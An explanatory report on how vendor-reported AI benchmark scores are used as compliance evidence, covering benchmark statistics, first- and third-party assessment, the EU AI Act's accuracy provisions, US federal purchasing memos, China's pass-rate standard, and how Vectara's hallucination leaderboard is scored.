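# Vendor-reported benchmark scores as compliance evidence in AI regulation and procurement

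## Benchmark scores, who reports them, and what compliance evidence is

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish test scores for them, and buyers and regulators often accept the scores as proof that a system is accurate or safe enough. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers devised benchmarks to compare models, but they are now also used in sales and law. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new AI tools and notes that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, refers to benchmarks in several provisions.

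The vendor often reports the score. "Vendor" here means whoever sells the system, whether they built the underlying model or resell someone else's.

### What a benchmark is

Each item in a typical benchmark pairs an input with the answer the test's makers want. The items should not be in the model's training data, since otherwise a good result may only reflect memorization. A scoring rule, or metric, turns the model's answers into a number.

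LeaseCheck, an invented example of a benchmark, has 200 questions about commercial leases. Each item has a lease, a question such as "On what date can the tenant first end this lease?" and a lawyer's reference answer. An answer with the right date or sum earns one point, and any other answer earns none. A model that gets 184 questions right scores 92%. That percentage is the headline score, the single number people quote as the benchmark result.

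The headline score leaves out a lot even when nobody misuses it. All 16 wrong answers might concern leases with unusual termination clauses, which could be the only leases a buyer needs help with. Real benchmarks have similar internal divisions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on "MATH", which is actually the accuracy on one part of one test within a family of mathematics tests.

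Chance also affects the score. If the 200 questions are a fair sample of lease questions in general, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.92 × 0.08/200), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so the model's accuracy on such questions is plausibly between 88% and 96%. A rival model that scores 90% on the same test may be just as good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied a newer statistical method to the results of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Buyers can use error bars only if they are reported with the scores.

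### From the test run to the compliance file

Suppose the developer of the lease-reading model hopes to sell it to city governments. On 3 March its engineers run the 200 questions. They log the exact version of the model, the prompt (the instructions given with each question), the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) and the maximum answer length. They also log that the model tried each question five times and that its most frequent answer counted. With one try per question, the same model gets 87%.

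The developer reduces the log to one table row in the model card, its public description of the model. The row gives LeaseCheck as 92%, with a footnote about the five tries. The sales brochure says "92% accuracy on commercial leases" and omits the footnote. A reseller then builds the model into a contract-review product, adds a document search and a content filter, and bids for a contract with a city that requires at least 90% accuracy. The bid describes the whole system as "92% accurate". The city's procurement officer writes "accuracy requirement met, 92%, see vendor's documents" in the compliance file, the record an auditor would check to find out why the city bought the product. By then the developer has replaced the March version of the model.

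The last entry credits the reseller's product with a score that nobody measured on it, although each step leading there looks like ordinary shortening. The city will probably get one try per question, and therefore a score closer to 87%, because five tries cost about five times as much. Even the interval around the original score extended below the city's threshold.

*A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, an article by the AI evaluation research group TAIRC, describes the same problem in real bids. An agency can receive hundreds of pages and still not know which model and configuration produced the results. Documents with no false statements can also become outdated when the vendor changes the model without updating them. TAIRC recommends that agencies reject a screenshot of a benchmark result unless it comes with the benchmark and model versions, the test conditions,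 the scoring method and an explanation of why the test is relevant to the agency's work.

Little of that detail reaches the public record. Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether they included the minimum information needed to repeat each test. For most tests, that meant only two settings, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' entries filled 16.6% of the required fields on average, and the developers' entries filled none. These figures probably overstate what developers withhold, since a setting mentioned in the prose of a technical report may never reach a database of results. The sample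 of 180 pairs is also small. But a buyer who relies on a leaderboard or a brochure sees no more detail than the database contains.

A report can look specific and still omit important details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), an audit, gives only partial credit to a paper that says "We evaluate on SWE-bench Verified", a well-known test of software repair, without identifying the release. For full credit on sampling, a paper must name the method and the number of tries per task.

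Press coverage also omits details. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a Google model's result on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The article's text gives the test version and specifies that 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, but the headline omits both details. The 45% condition matters because a model that declined every question would never state a falsehood.

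### First-, second- and third-party assessment

Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that goods meet requirements, which makers of products such as pipes and kettles had to do long before AI. In product law, it usually means the procedure by which a maker shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, classifies conformity assessment by who does it.

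| Kind of assessment | Who does the checking | Typical AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The seller, or a tester that the seller hires and controls | Scores in a model card, a launch announcement or a bid |
| Second-party | The buyer, or someone who acts for buyers or users | An agency's trial of a product on its own documents |
| Third-party | A body independent of the seller, with no interest as a user | A public institute's test on questions that developers have not seen |

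ISO/IEC class an outside consultant's report as first-party rather than third-party evidence if the seller controls the consultant. Their standard counts consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users, whereas NIST puts government in a separate category. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an example of third-party testing, in which NIST tests models on data their developers have not had a chance to see.

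Whether a result is first-party or third-party depends on the tester's relation to the product, so one table of results can contain both kinds of evidence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 evaluation sources published after the models' release. In 20 of them, a company had tested its own model alongside competitors' models, and the study counted the results for the company's own model as first-party and the rest as third-party. That is formally correct, but few buyers would call a competitor a neutral examiner. A competitor has what the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, but it can easily lack impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome.

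Many AI scores in circulation come from companies that did not build the model but do business in the same market. Vectara, which sells a platform for answering questions from a customer's own documents, runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. A model's rate is the share of its summaries that Vectara's own classifier judges to contain unsupported statements. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* explains that the leaderboard uses the commercial version of that classifier, and ends with an invitation to a free trial. In May 2025 the company added a product that corrects hallucinations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025). That August, one of Vectara's own models ranked near the top of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, with a rate of 0.9%.

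The chip maker Intel used the leaderboard to promote a small language model, Neural Chat 7B. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, first published on Vectara's site, gives the model a hallucination rate of 2.8% and ranks it ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4, at 3%. The article describes Intel and Vectara as partners and invites readers to sign up for Vectara's service. It gives no sample size or error bar. On a test of 1,000 summaries, the standard error of a 3% rate would be about half a percentage point, more than twice the difference between the two models.

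Whether such a score counts as third-party evidence depends on the definition. Vectara did not make Intel's model and had no plan to use it, which seems to be enough for ISO/IEC. NIST's plainer definition also requires that a third party have no interest in transactions between seller and buyer, and a partner with a related product to sell has at least some interest. The same doubt applies to Artificial Analysis, which describes itself as independent and sells advice, data and custom benchmarking to companies across the AI industry, including model makers. When Ant Group launched its model Ling-2.6-flash in April 2026, its press release quoted Artificial Analysis's score for the model. None of this shows that any of the scores are wrong, and a benchmarking company has good reason to protect the reputation it depends on. But a compliance file that records such a score as "independent" omits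 the tester's commercial interests, which an auditor would want to know about.

### Compliance evidence and three questions about a score

Compliance evidence is material that a buyer or regulator accepts as showing that a product meets a legal or contractual requirement. In the standard account, a test result is only an input to the decision about whether it does. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), describes the steps in order. A test produces a report, someone uses the report to decide whether the product meets the requirement, and only then does anyone issue a statement that it does. The city's procurement officer merged these steps by copying a percentage into a box marked "requirement met". A proper decision would have to address three questions, and a good answer to one would not settle the others.

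Verification, which ISO/IEC define as "confirmation of truthfulness", checks whether this version of the model, under these settings, got the reported score. It requires logs or a second run by someone else. Second runs are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences will come from sampling noise, which the threshold does not account for, and some from different settings, so a disagreement does not mean that anyone made a number up.

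Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. "Hallucination rate", for example, can mean different things. In the Intel article, it concerns summaries of a supplied text. On AA-Omniscience, it is the share of the questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. If a model gets at least 45% of the questions right, a rate of 4.2% on the rest comes to at most 2.3% of all questions, which most readers would not expect from "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". A model could do well on either measure and badly on the other. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but ignores its heating element, and so cannot give confidence that the pot is safe.

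**Does it apply to the buyer's use?** LeaseCheck might test lease reading very well and still be irrelevant to a city that wants help with construction contracts. ISO/IEC calls this issue validation, which concerns plausibility for a specific intended use. TAIRC argues that an agency has to assess the model inside a particular system doing a defined job, since document search, filters and instructions can all change the results. For a tool that summarises official documents, the group would want separate counts of unsupported claims, omitted provisions and wrong citations, because a single accuracy figure would hide the errors that matter most.

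Third-party testing mainly helps establish whether a reported score is accurate. But an independent body can correctly re-run a poor test, or choose questions that don't resemble the buyer's work.

### Why buyers accept the numbers

Buyers have sensible reasons to use these scores. Published scores are free to the buyer, available when bids arrive, and put every product on one scale, at least when the vendors ran the same test in the same way. Eriksson and colleagues note that AI companies also see benchmarks as relatively cheap and quick, and may run them throughout development.

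Testing a product properly takes people who can design a trial, documents that resemble the real work, and enough access to the system to run it many times. Most buyers lack some of these. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every evaluation objective. Guidance on running the tests does not always cover how to interpret the results. For example, the best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes interpretation from its scope.

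For a small agency, the realistic alternative to a benchmark score is often a demonstration prepared by the seller. The score is better because it is at least a definite claim that someone could later check. TAIRC suggest that agencies with little capacity share testing facilities, narrow the use they are buying for, or require the vendor to support a trial. All of these take longer than reading a score, and vendors know how much buyers rely on scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

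## What laws and purchasing rules accept as proof of performance

The city's contract in the lease example included a number, but most of the laws and government-wide purchasing rules that now cover AI do not. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and leaves the figure to the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. US federal rules tell agencies to collect documents in which vendors often include benchmark scores. China has set numerical pass rates, though mainly for forbidden content. Neither the EU's accuracy provisions nor the US texts discussed here set a maximum hallucination rate or name a leaderboard, so a leaderboard position alone cannot satisfy them.

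### The EU's accuracy requirement

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Act has a direct accuracy rule only for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses in education, law enforcement, public services and some other fields. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under existing EU safety law, such as an MRI scanner. A tool that answers questions about a city's leases would probably be neither, so its only accuracy requirement would be the one the city wrote into the contract.

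Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The Commission must also "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement) authorities, but this does not require providers to use benchmarks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

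"Accuracy" has a broader meaning under the Act than in machine learning, where it means the share of predictions that are correct. When the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A benchmark percentage is therefore relevant to the accuracy requirement only to the extent that the benchmark resembles the system's intended task.

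The provider also has to keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which include:

- the version of the system and its intended purpose
- the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data and the metrics
- test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the system will be used
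- a description of why the metrics suit this particular system

Such a file would have to contain almost everything that was in the lease developer's test log but missing from the city's compliance file. However, it is meant for authorities and outside assessors, while the buyer gets the instructions for use.

Smaller companies may soon file less information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" firms supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The Commission has to design the form. Many AI vendors are small, so it matters a good deal whether the form still requires the test logs and the reasons for choosing a metric.

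### Four choices behind a declared figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a claim of accuracy doesn't mean much until somebody has chosen which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what level to accept. They call these four choices "techno-normative" because each is partly a technical matter and partly a judgement about which errors people should have to put up with. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in pictures of moles, and they begin with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate.

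To illustrate the problem, suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma. It tries two tools and, for comparison, a rule that classifies everyone as healthy.

| | Tool A | Tool B | "Everyone is healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Healthy people flagged, out of 9,980 | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 96.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
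| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | 4.3% | 20% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 93.0% | 74.8% | 50% |

The rule that finds no cancer has the highest accuracy. Tool B scores higher than Tool A on accuracy and precision, but lower on recall and on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas caught and the share of healthy people cleared. Either provider could truthfully declare a metric on which its tool scores higher than the other. Annex IV requires providers to justify the metric, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe which metric to use for a given purpose or what form the justification should take.

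Combining metrics hides the judgement further. A common combination is the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The developer picks β, and a higher β gives recall more weight. Tool B scores higher than Tool A with β = 1 (0.29 to 0.08) and β = 4 (0.46 to 0.41), but Tool A scores higher with β = 5 (0.51 to 0.47). It is hard to see what view about missed cancers and needless follow-up examinations would lead a developer to choose 4 or 5, and an inspector who sees only the final score would have to work backwards to find out. For this reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see separate figures as more transparent. The Act requires a breakdown by groups of people but does not explicitly require developers to report each metric separately.

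Tool A's recall is based on only 20 of the 10,000 people in the trial, those who had melanoma. Its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or 6.7 percentage points, so the tool might miss more than a fifth of melanomas. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, say, men and women the same in the training and test data. Doing this for sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis at once requires a very large dataset, so developers usually balance each property separately. That can leave too few Black women, for example, to measure how well the tool works for them. If pictures of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the score is also a weaker guide to how the tool will do with new patients.

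The acceptance threshold depends on the job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. Software that replaced those checks would have to outperform the dermatologists, but software that only supplemented visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level. Even "as good as a human" is ambiguous, because it could mean the average doctor or the best one. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers. That is a fair defence of the drafting, but it means that two providers can both follow Article 15 and still give buyers figures that cannot be compared.

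### Who checks the provider's work

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, read together with the July amendment, the proof of performance required depends on the kind of system. Some systems need assessment by a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the purpose.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
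|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications and chooses to assess the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

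Most Annex III uses therefore involve no outside assessor before sale. The provider follows the Act's Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies its own quality management system, then examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the system complies. In ISO/IEC's terms, the whole process is first-party assessment. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit. The Commission can later extend notified-body checks to these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity to carry out the checks. This suggests that a shortage of assessors is part of the reason for the present arrangement.

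The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives notified bodies considerable formal powers. They can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, and can demand more evidence or more tests. A notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must run adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can see the trained model, including its parameters, only after other ways of checking have failed. Still, the examination begins with the provider's documents and tests, and the provider generally chooses the notified body.

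The July amendment adds a rule for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If the law requires third-party assessment of such a system, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, is responsible for testing it before sale. The Commission must delegate the testing to third-party organizations called notified bodies, but the provider pays them directly, as is normal in product certification.

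Under the amended law, a company, such as a reseller, that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes the provider and needs an accuracy figure for its own product. The original provider must then disclose known limitations, give access for testing and hand over enough documentation to assess compliance. If the lease product had been high-risk, these duties would have covered most of what the reseller lacked. The original provider is exempt from them, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, which it can do in its terms of use.

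National market surveillance authorities can intervene if a system turns out not to comply after sale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements at €15 million. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can order access, appoint independent experts, and fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect or misleading information. So the EU provides for outside checks on self-assessed figures, but mostly after purchase.

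### Late rules and an unfinished standard

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to the dates in the table above, citing the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A public agency that in 2027 buys a tool for assessing benefit claims could use it for about three years without an accuracy declaration under Article 15, unless it asks for one in the contract.

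The delayed standards matter because they will determine what evidence counts in practice. As Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, European standards bodies write a standard at the Commission's request, and it becomes "harmonised" when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that the provider has met the corresponding legal requirement. The provider no longer has to defend its own testing method line by line.

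The draft standard prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. The standards bodies listed it as "under drafting" on 10 January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but to leave the hard choices to providers. A general standard could hardly make those choices itself because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a common set of methods, with separate profiles that set thresholds for each sector. They also propose that providers report confidence intervals and supply test environments in which others can rerun the tests.

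Without sector profiles, a provider could follow the standard correctly and earn the presumption of conformity while setting its own pass mark. However, the delay in finishing the standard may mean more outside checking of high-risk biometric systems than the finished standard would, because their providers cannot choose self-assessment while neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist.

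### Where a high score brings extra duties

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, mention benchmarks explicitly. Article 51, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act also presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Annex XIII lists criteria for decisions on individual models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins the list with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation, and puts benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities further down.

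No article of the Act names the benchmarks or a score. Under the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, the benchmarks need only be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a proposal to meet this requirement by applying principal components analysis to results from a varied set of existing benchmarks. This statistical method finds the few underlying dimensions along which models differ most, and a model's position on them indicates whether it belongs with the most advanced ones. The result should be less sensitive to a fluke on any one test, but any errors the scores share will carry over.

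Here a high score can bring a developer extra obligations, so a developer who wants to avoid them has an incentive to score low, the reverse of the usual one. The computation threshold makes it harder to avoid obligations this way because it does not depend on any test. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models also make commitments about independent evaluators.

### What US agencies ask vendors for

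US federal policy works through contracts, so the evidence that counts is whatever an agency asks the vendor to provide. The main text on language models is memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management rules to agencies. Vought signed it as OMB's director on 11 December 2025. It implements an executive order that requires models the government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

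The memo requires agencies to request four things in every solicitation for a large language model (LLM): an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. It describes cards as often containing "model evaluation scores on LLM benchmarks", but it does not specify any tests or require a card to include scores. An agency that wants more for a particular use can ask for enhanced disclosure, which may include the vendor's bias tests and their methodology, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. In both cases, the vendor produces the scores. The enhanced list also includes tools for comparing models' outputs, which an agency could use to do some testing itself.

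Vought also asks agencies buying through a reseller to consider that how much they learn may depend on the original developer's willingness to cooperate through the reseller. If the solicitation says so, an agency may use the disclosures to compare bids as well as to check compliance, in which case a vendor's own scores could help decide who wins.

The memo is enforced through its materiality clause, under which agencies should identify the requirements on the two principles and their related disclosures as material to eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct noncompliance. The memo does not list an inflated benchmark score as a breach, and an agency that discovered one would seemingly have to show that the model itself fell short or that the vendor had not disclosed what it should. Unless OMB extends it, the memo lapses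 on 11 December 2027, nine days after the EU's first high-risk rules take effect.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects above all to vendors evaluating themselves. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has long campaigned for independent evaluation of AI that governments buy. Hickok notes that the AI industry often develops the benchmarks, that companies can optimise for popular ones, and that the government "cannot outsource its testing" to those who benefit from the results. System cards are also an uncertain source of evidence, because the memo sets no minimum level of detail. xAI published no system card when it first released Grok 4. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most large model developers already had such contracts. Michael Kratsios, the White House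 science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok reported in March 2026 that the administration had not acted on this.

Most of these points follow from the memo's text, but one needs qualification. Hickok contrasts M-26-04 with M-25-22, an April 2025 memo on AI purchasing that Hickok reads as requiring independent evaluation. But M-26-04 presents itself as a complement to M-25-22 and repeatedly refers agencies to it. If Hickok's reading is correct, the earlier memo's testing requirement should still apply to language models, even though M-26-04 does not repeat it. A busy contracting officer working from the newer checklist could still easily miss that requirement.

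Individual agencies and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, turn these memos into contract language. M-26-04 said the GSA would provide sample transparency terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, goes well beyond M-26-04, which has the same title. Under the letter, officers should include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations, and systems must undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security and robustness before use. The letter does not apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

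The contract clause attached to the letter is less demanding about accuracy than the letter. Under the clause, the contractor warrants that it developed the system with "reasonably designed processes", including "evaluation on appropriate benchmarks". This warranty covers how the contractor worked, so a contractor who ran sensible benchmarks and got mediocre results would have met it. The enforceable minimum has to come from the threshold the contracting officer writes into the solicitation.

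The letter mentions independent testing, but under the clause the contractor tests for bias and re-verifies compliance each year, and the government gets a summary on request. The bias tests are to use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves unclear who writes the questions. The clause still improves on a bare score, because the contractor must keep results from accuracy benchmarks "in domains relevant to the Government's use" and give advance notice of material changes likely to affect factuality. With such a notice requirement, the city would have known that the developer had replaced the March version of its lease model.

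The department has remedies short of cancelling the contract. It can issue a notice of noncompliance and give the contractor a deadline to fix the problem at its own expense. If that fails, it can withhold payment, suspend particular AI functions or record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation, which other agencies may read before awarding a contract. These remedies are more practical than termination because an agency that depends on a system may not want to lose it.

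### China's numerical pass rates

Chinese regulators have written pass marks into a general standard, which EU and US rule-makers avoided doing. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, covers generative AI services for the public. A provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents a service from passing by refusing everything. TC260-003 became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

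These tests mostly check whether a service produces prohibited, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content, and factual accuracy is a minor part of them. This makes a common pass mark easier to set, because the state has already decided which content is unacceptable. Despite the numerical thresholds, who does the testing differs little from the EU. The provider compiles the question bank, runs the assessment itself or hires an assessor, and submits the results to the regulator when it registers the service. A fixed threshold stops the provider from choosing its own pass mark, but unless the regulator runs its own tests, it doesn't prevent easy questions or lenient marking.

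### A declared figure as a promise

At least in the EU, there is a decent case for letting providers report their own scores, which critics tend to treat as advertising. Providers have to declare a figure and its metric in the instructions for use, so someone can hold them to it. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* describes the declaration as turning an internal number into "a public commitment". "Public" may be too strong for a figure in a product's instructions, but the figure is still a commitment. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, urges providers to give deployers this information clearly and without misleading statements. Deployers have to monitor how the system performs, so they may notice a shortfall. The provider also knows the system best and can test it most cheaply. The case depends on a wrong number having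 consequences.

The value of the promise depends on its wording. Suppose the lease vendor declares "92% on LeaseCheck, most frequent answer of five tries", and the city then finds that only 75% of answers about its own leases are right. The vendor has not broken its promise, because the declared figure was for LeaseCheck. Now suppose the contract requires at least 90% correct answers, with one try each, on 300 questions that the city has drawn from its own leases and had its own lawyers mark. A result of 75% would clearly breach the contract. Even 86% would be hard to attribute to chance, since the standard error at 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 1.7 points.

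Article 15 pushes providers some way towards the second kind of statement, because the accuracy level they declare must relate to the system's intended purpose. But the provider still chooses the metric, the test and the level, and has an obvious reason to declare a lower level in the instructions than it advertises in the brochure. A modest declared level is easy to meet and may be honest. If the brochure advertises a much higher one, the buyer's better remedy may be the law on deceptive marketing, which is already in force and needs no AI-specific accuracy rule, whereas no authority can enforce an Article 15 declaration before 2 December 2027.

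## How a summarization hallucination rate is measured, and how reliable its judge is

A simple rule can score the lease benchmark because each question has one right date or sum. Summaries are harder to score because two good summaries of the same lease may not share a single sentence, so someone has to compare each one with the original. Doing that by hand is slow and expensive, so many public hallucination rates come from a judge, a second AI model that checks the first one's output. A vendor's quoted rate therefore depends on the judge as well as on the vendor's model.

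Vectara's leaderboard is a good case to examine because the company has published its method and its results for well over a hundred models, and its researchers have published tests of the judge, some of them unflattering.

### From an article to a percentage

The current leaderboard, which Vectara introduced in late 2025, uses 7,731 private articles. About half are simple, like a first-person news feature on panic attacks. The rest are more complex, like a page from a processor manual on which pins control how the device starts up. The articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance, and the longest have 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or very roughly 24,000 words.

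Every model gets the same instructions with each article. It must write a concise summary, no longer than 20% of the article's length, using only the information in the article, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. If the article is unreadable or contains too little information to summarise, the model must reply with a fixed sentence that says so.

The judge is HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, named after Simon Hughes, who led its development. It takes an article and a summary as input and produces a score between 0 and 1. According to Vectara's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) leaderboard*, 1 means perfect consistency with the article and 0 means complete hallucination. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Articles that the model declined to summarise do not count, so the formula is:

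hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 / summaries the model wrote

If a model gets 1,000 articles, declines 40 and writes 960 summaries, of which 48 score below 0.5, its hallucination rate is 48/960, or 5%. If it had also declined 20 of the articles it got wrong, its rate would be 28/940, or 3%. Vectara deals with this by publishing an answer rate beside each hallucination rate. In the example, the answer rate would fall from 96% to 94%, and the model would drop off Vectara's list of the 25 best, which includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time. But a bid can quote the 3% without the 94%, so the answer rate only helps people who check Vectara's table.

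Because of the cut-off, a summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly invented if both score below 0.5. A model can also lower its rate by writing shorter summaries, since each additional sentence is another chance for an error. If each sentence had a 0.5% chance of containing an unsupported statement, independently of the others, 2% of four-sentence summaries would contain at least one, compared with 9.5% of twenty-sentence summaries.

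### What the percentage leaves out

HHEM compares a summary only with its source text. If a lease has a typo in its termination date, a summary that repeats the wrong date should pass because it matches the source, while one that corrects the date without saying so may fail.

Omissions do not count either. A summary that leaves out the termination clause can be consistent with the lease and still be useless to the city. In the questions and answers that accompanied the old leaderboard, Vectara agreed that a program which simply copied the original text would get a perfect score, but replied that such a program would do badly at everything else and that "we do not recommend using this as a standalone metric". That answer is reasonable for a researcher who runs a dozen tests, but less helpful to a procurement officer who has only this score.

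The rate also does not cover questions that a chatbot answers without a supplied text, but the same document calls it "a good analogue" for how truthful models are overall. Vectara's *Cut the Bull*, the company's original explanation of the method, is more careful. It says that the test can help estimate how accurate a search-based system is "when provided with accurate search results". If the city's document search finds the wrong lease, a faithful summary of it will still give the city a wrong answer.

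Other companies, including OpenAI, use the term "hallucination rate" for different tests. OpenAI's rate for its model Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

People who repeat the figure tend to leave out these limits. eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024), written for people who handle documents in lawsuits, reported that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo "both hallucinate about 3 percent of the time". The article quoted the summarization prompt, but on its own the sentence seems to describe a general property of the models. The HHEM score also appears in policy material such as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which describes it as a way to enable disclosures to stakeholders about a model's reliability.

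### Longer articles and higher rates

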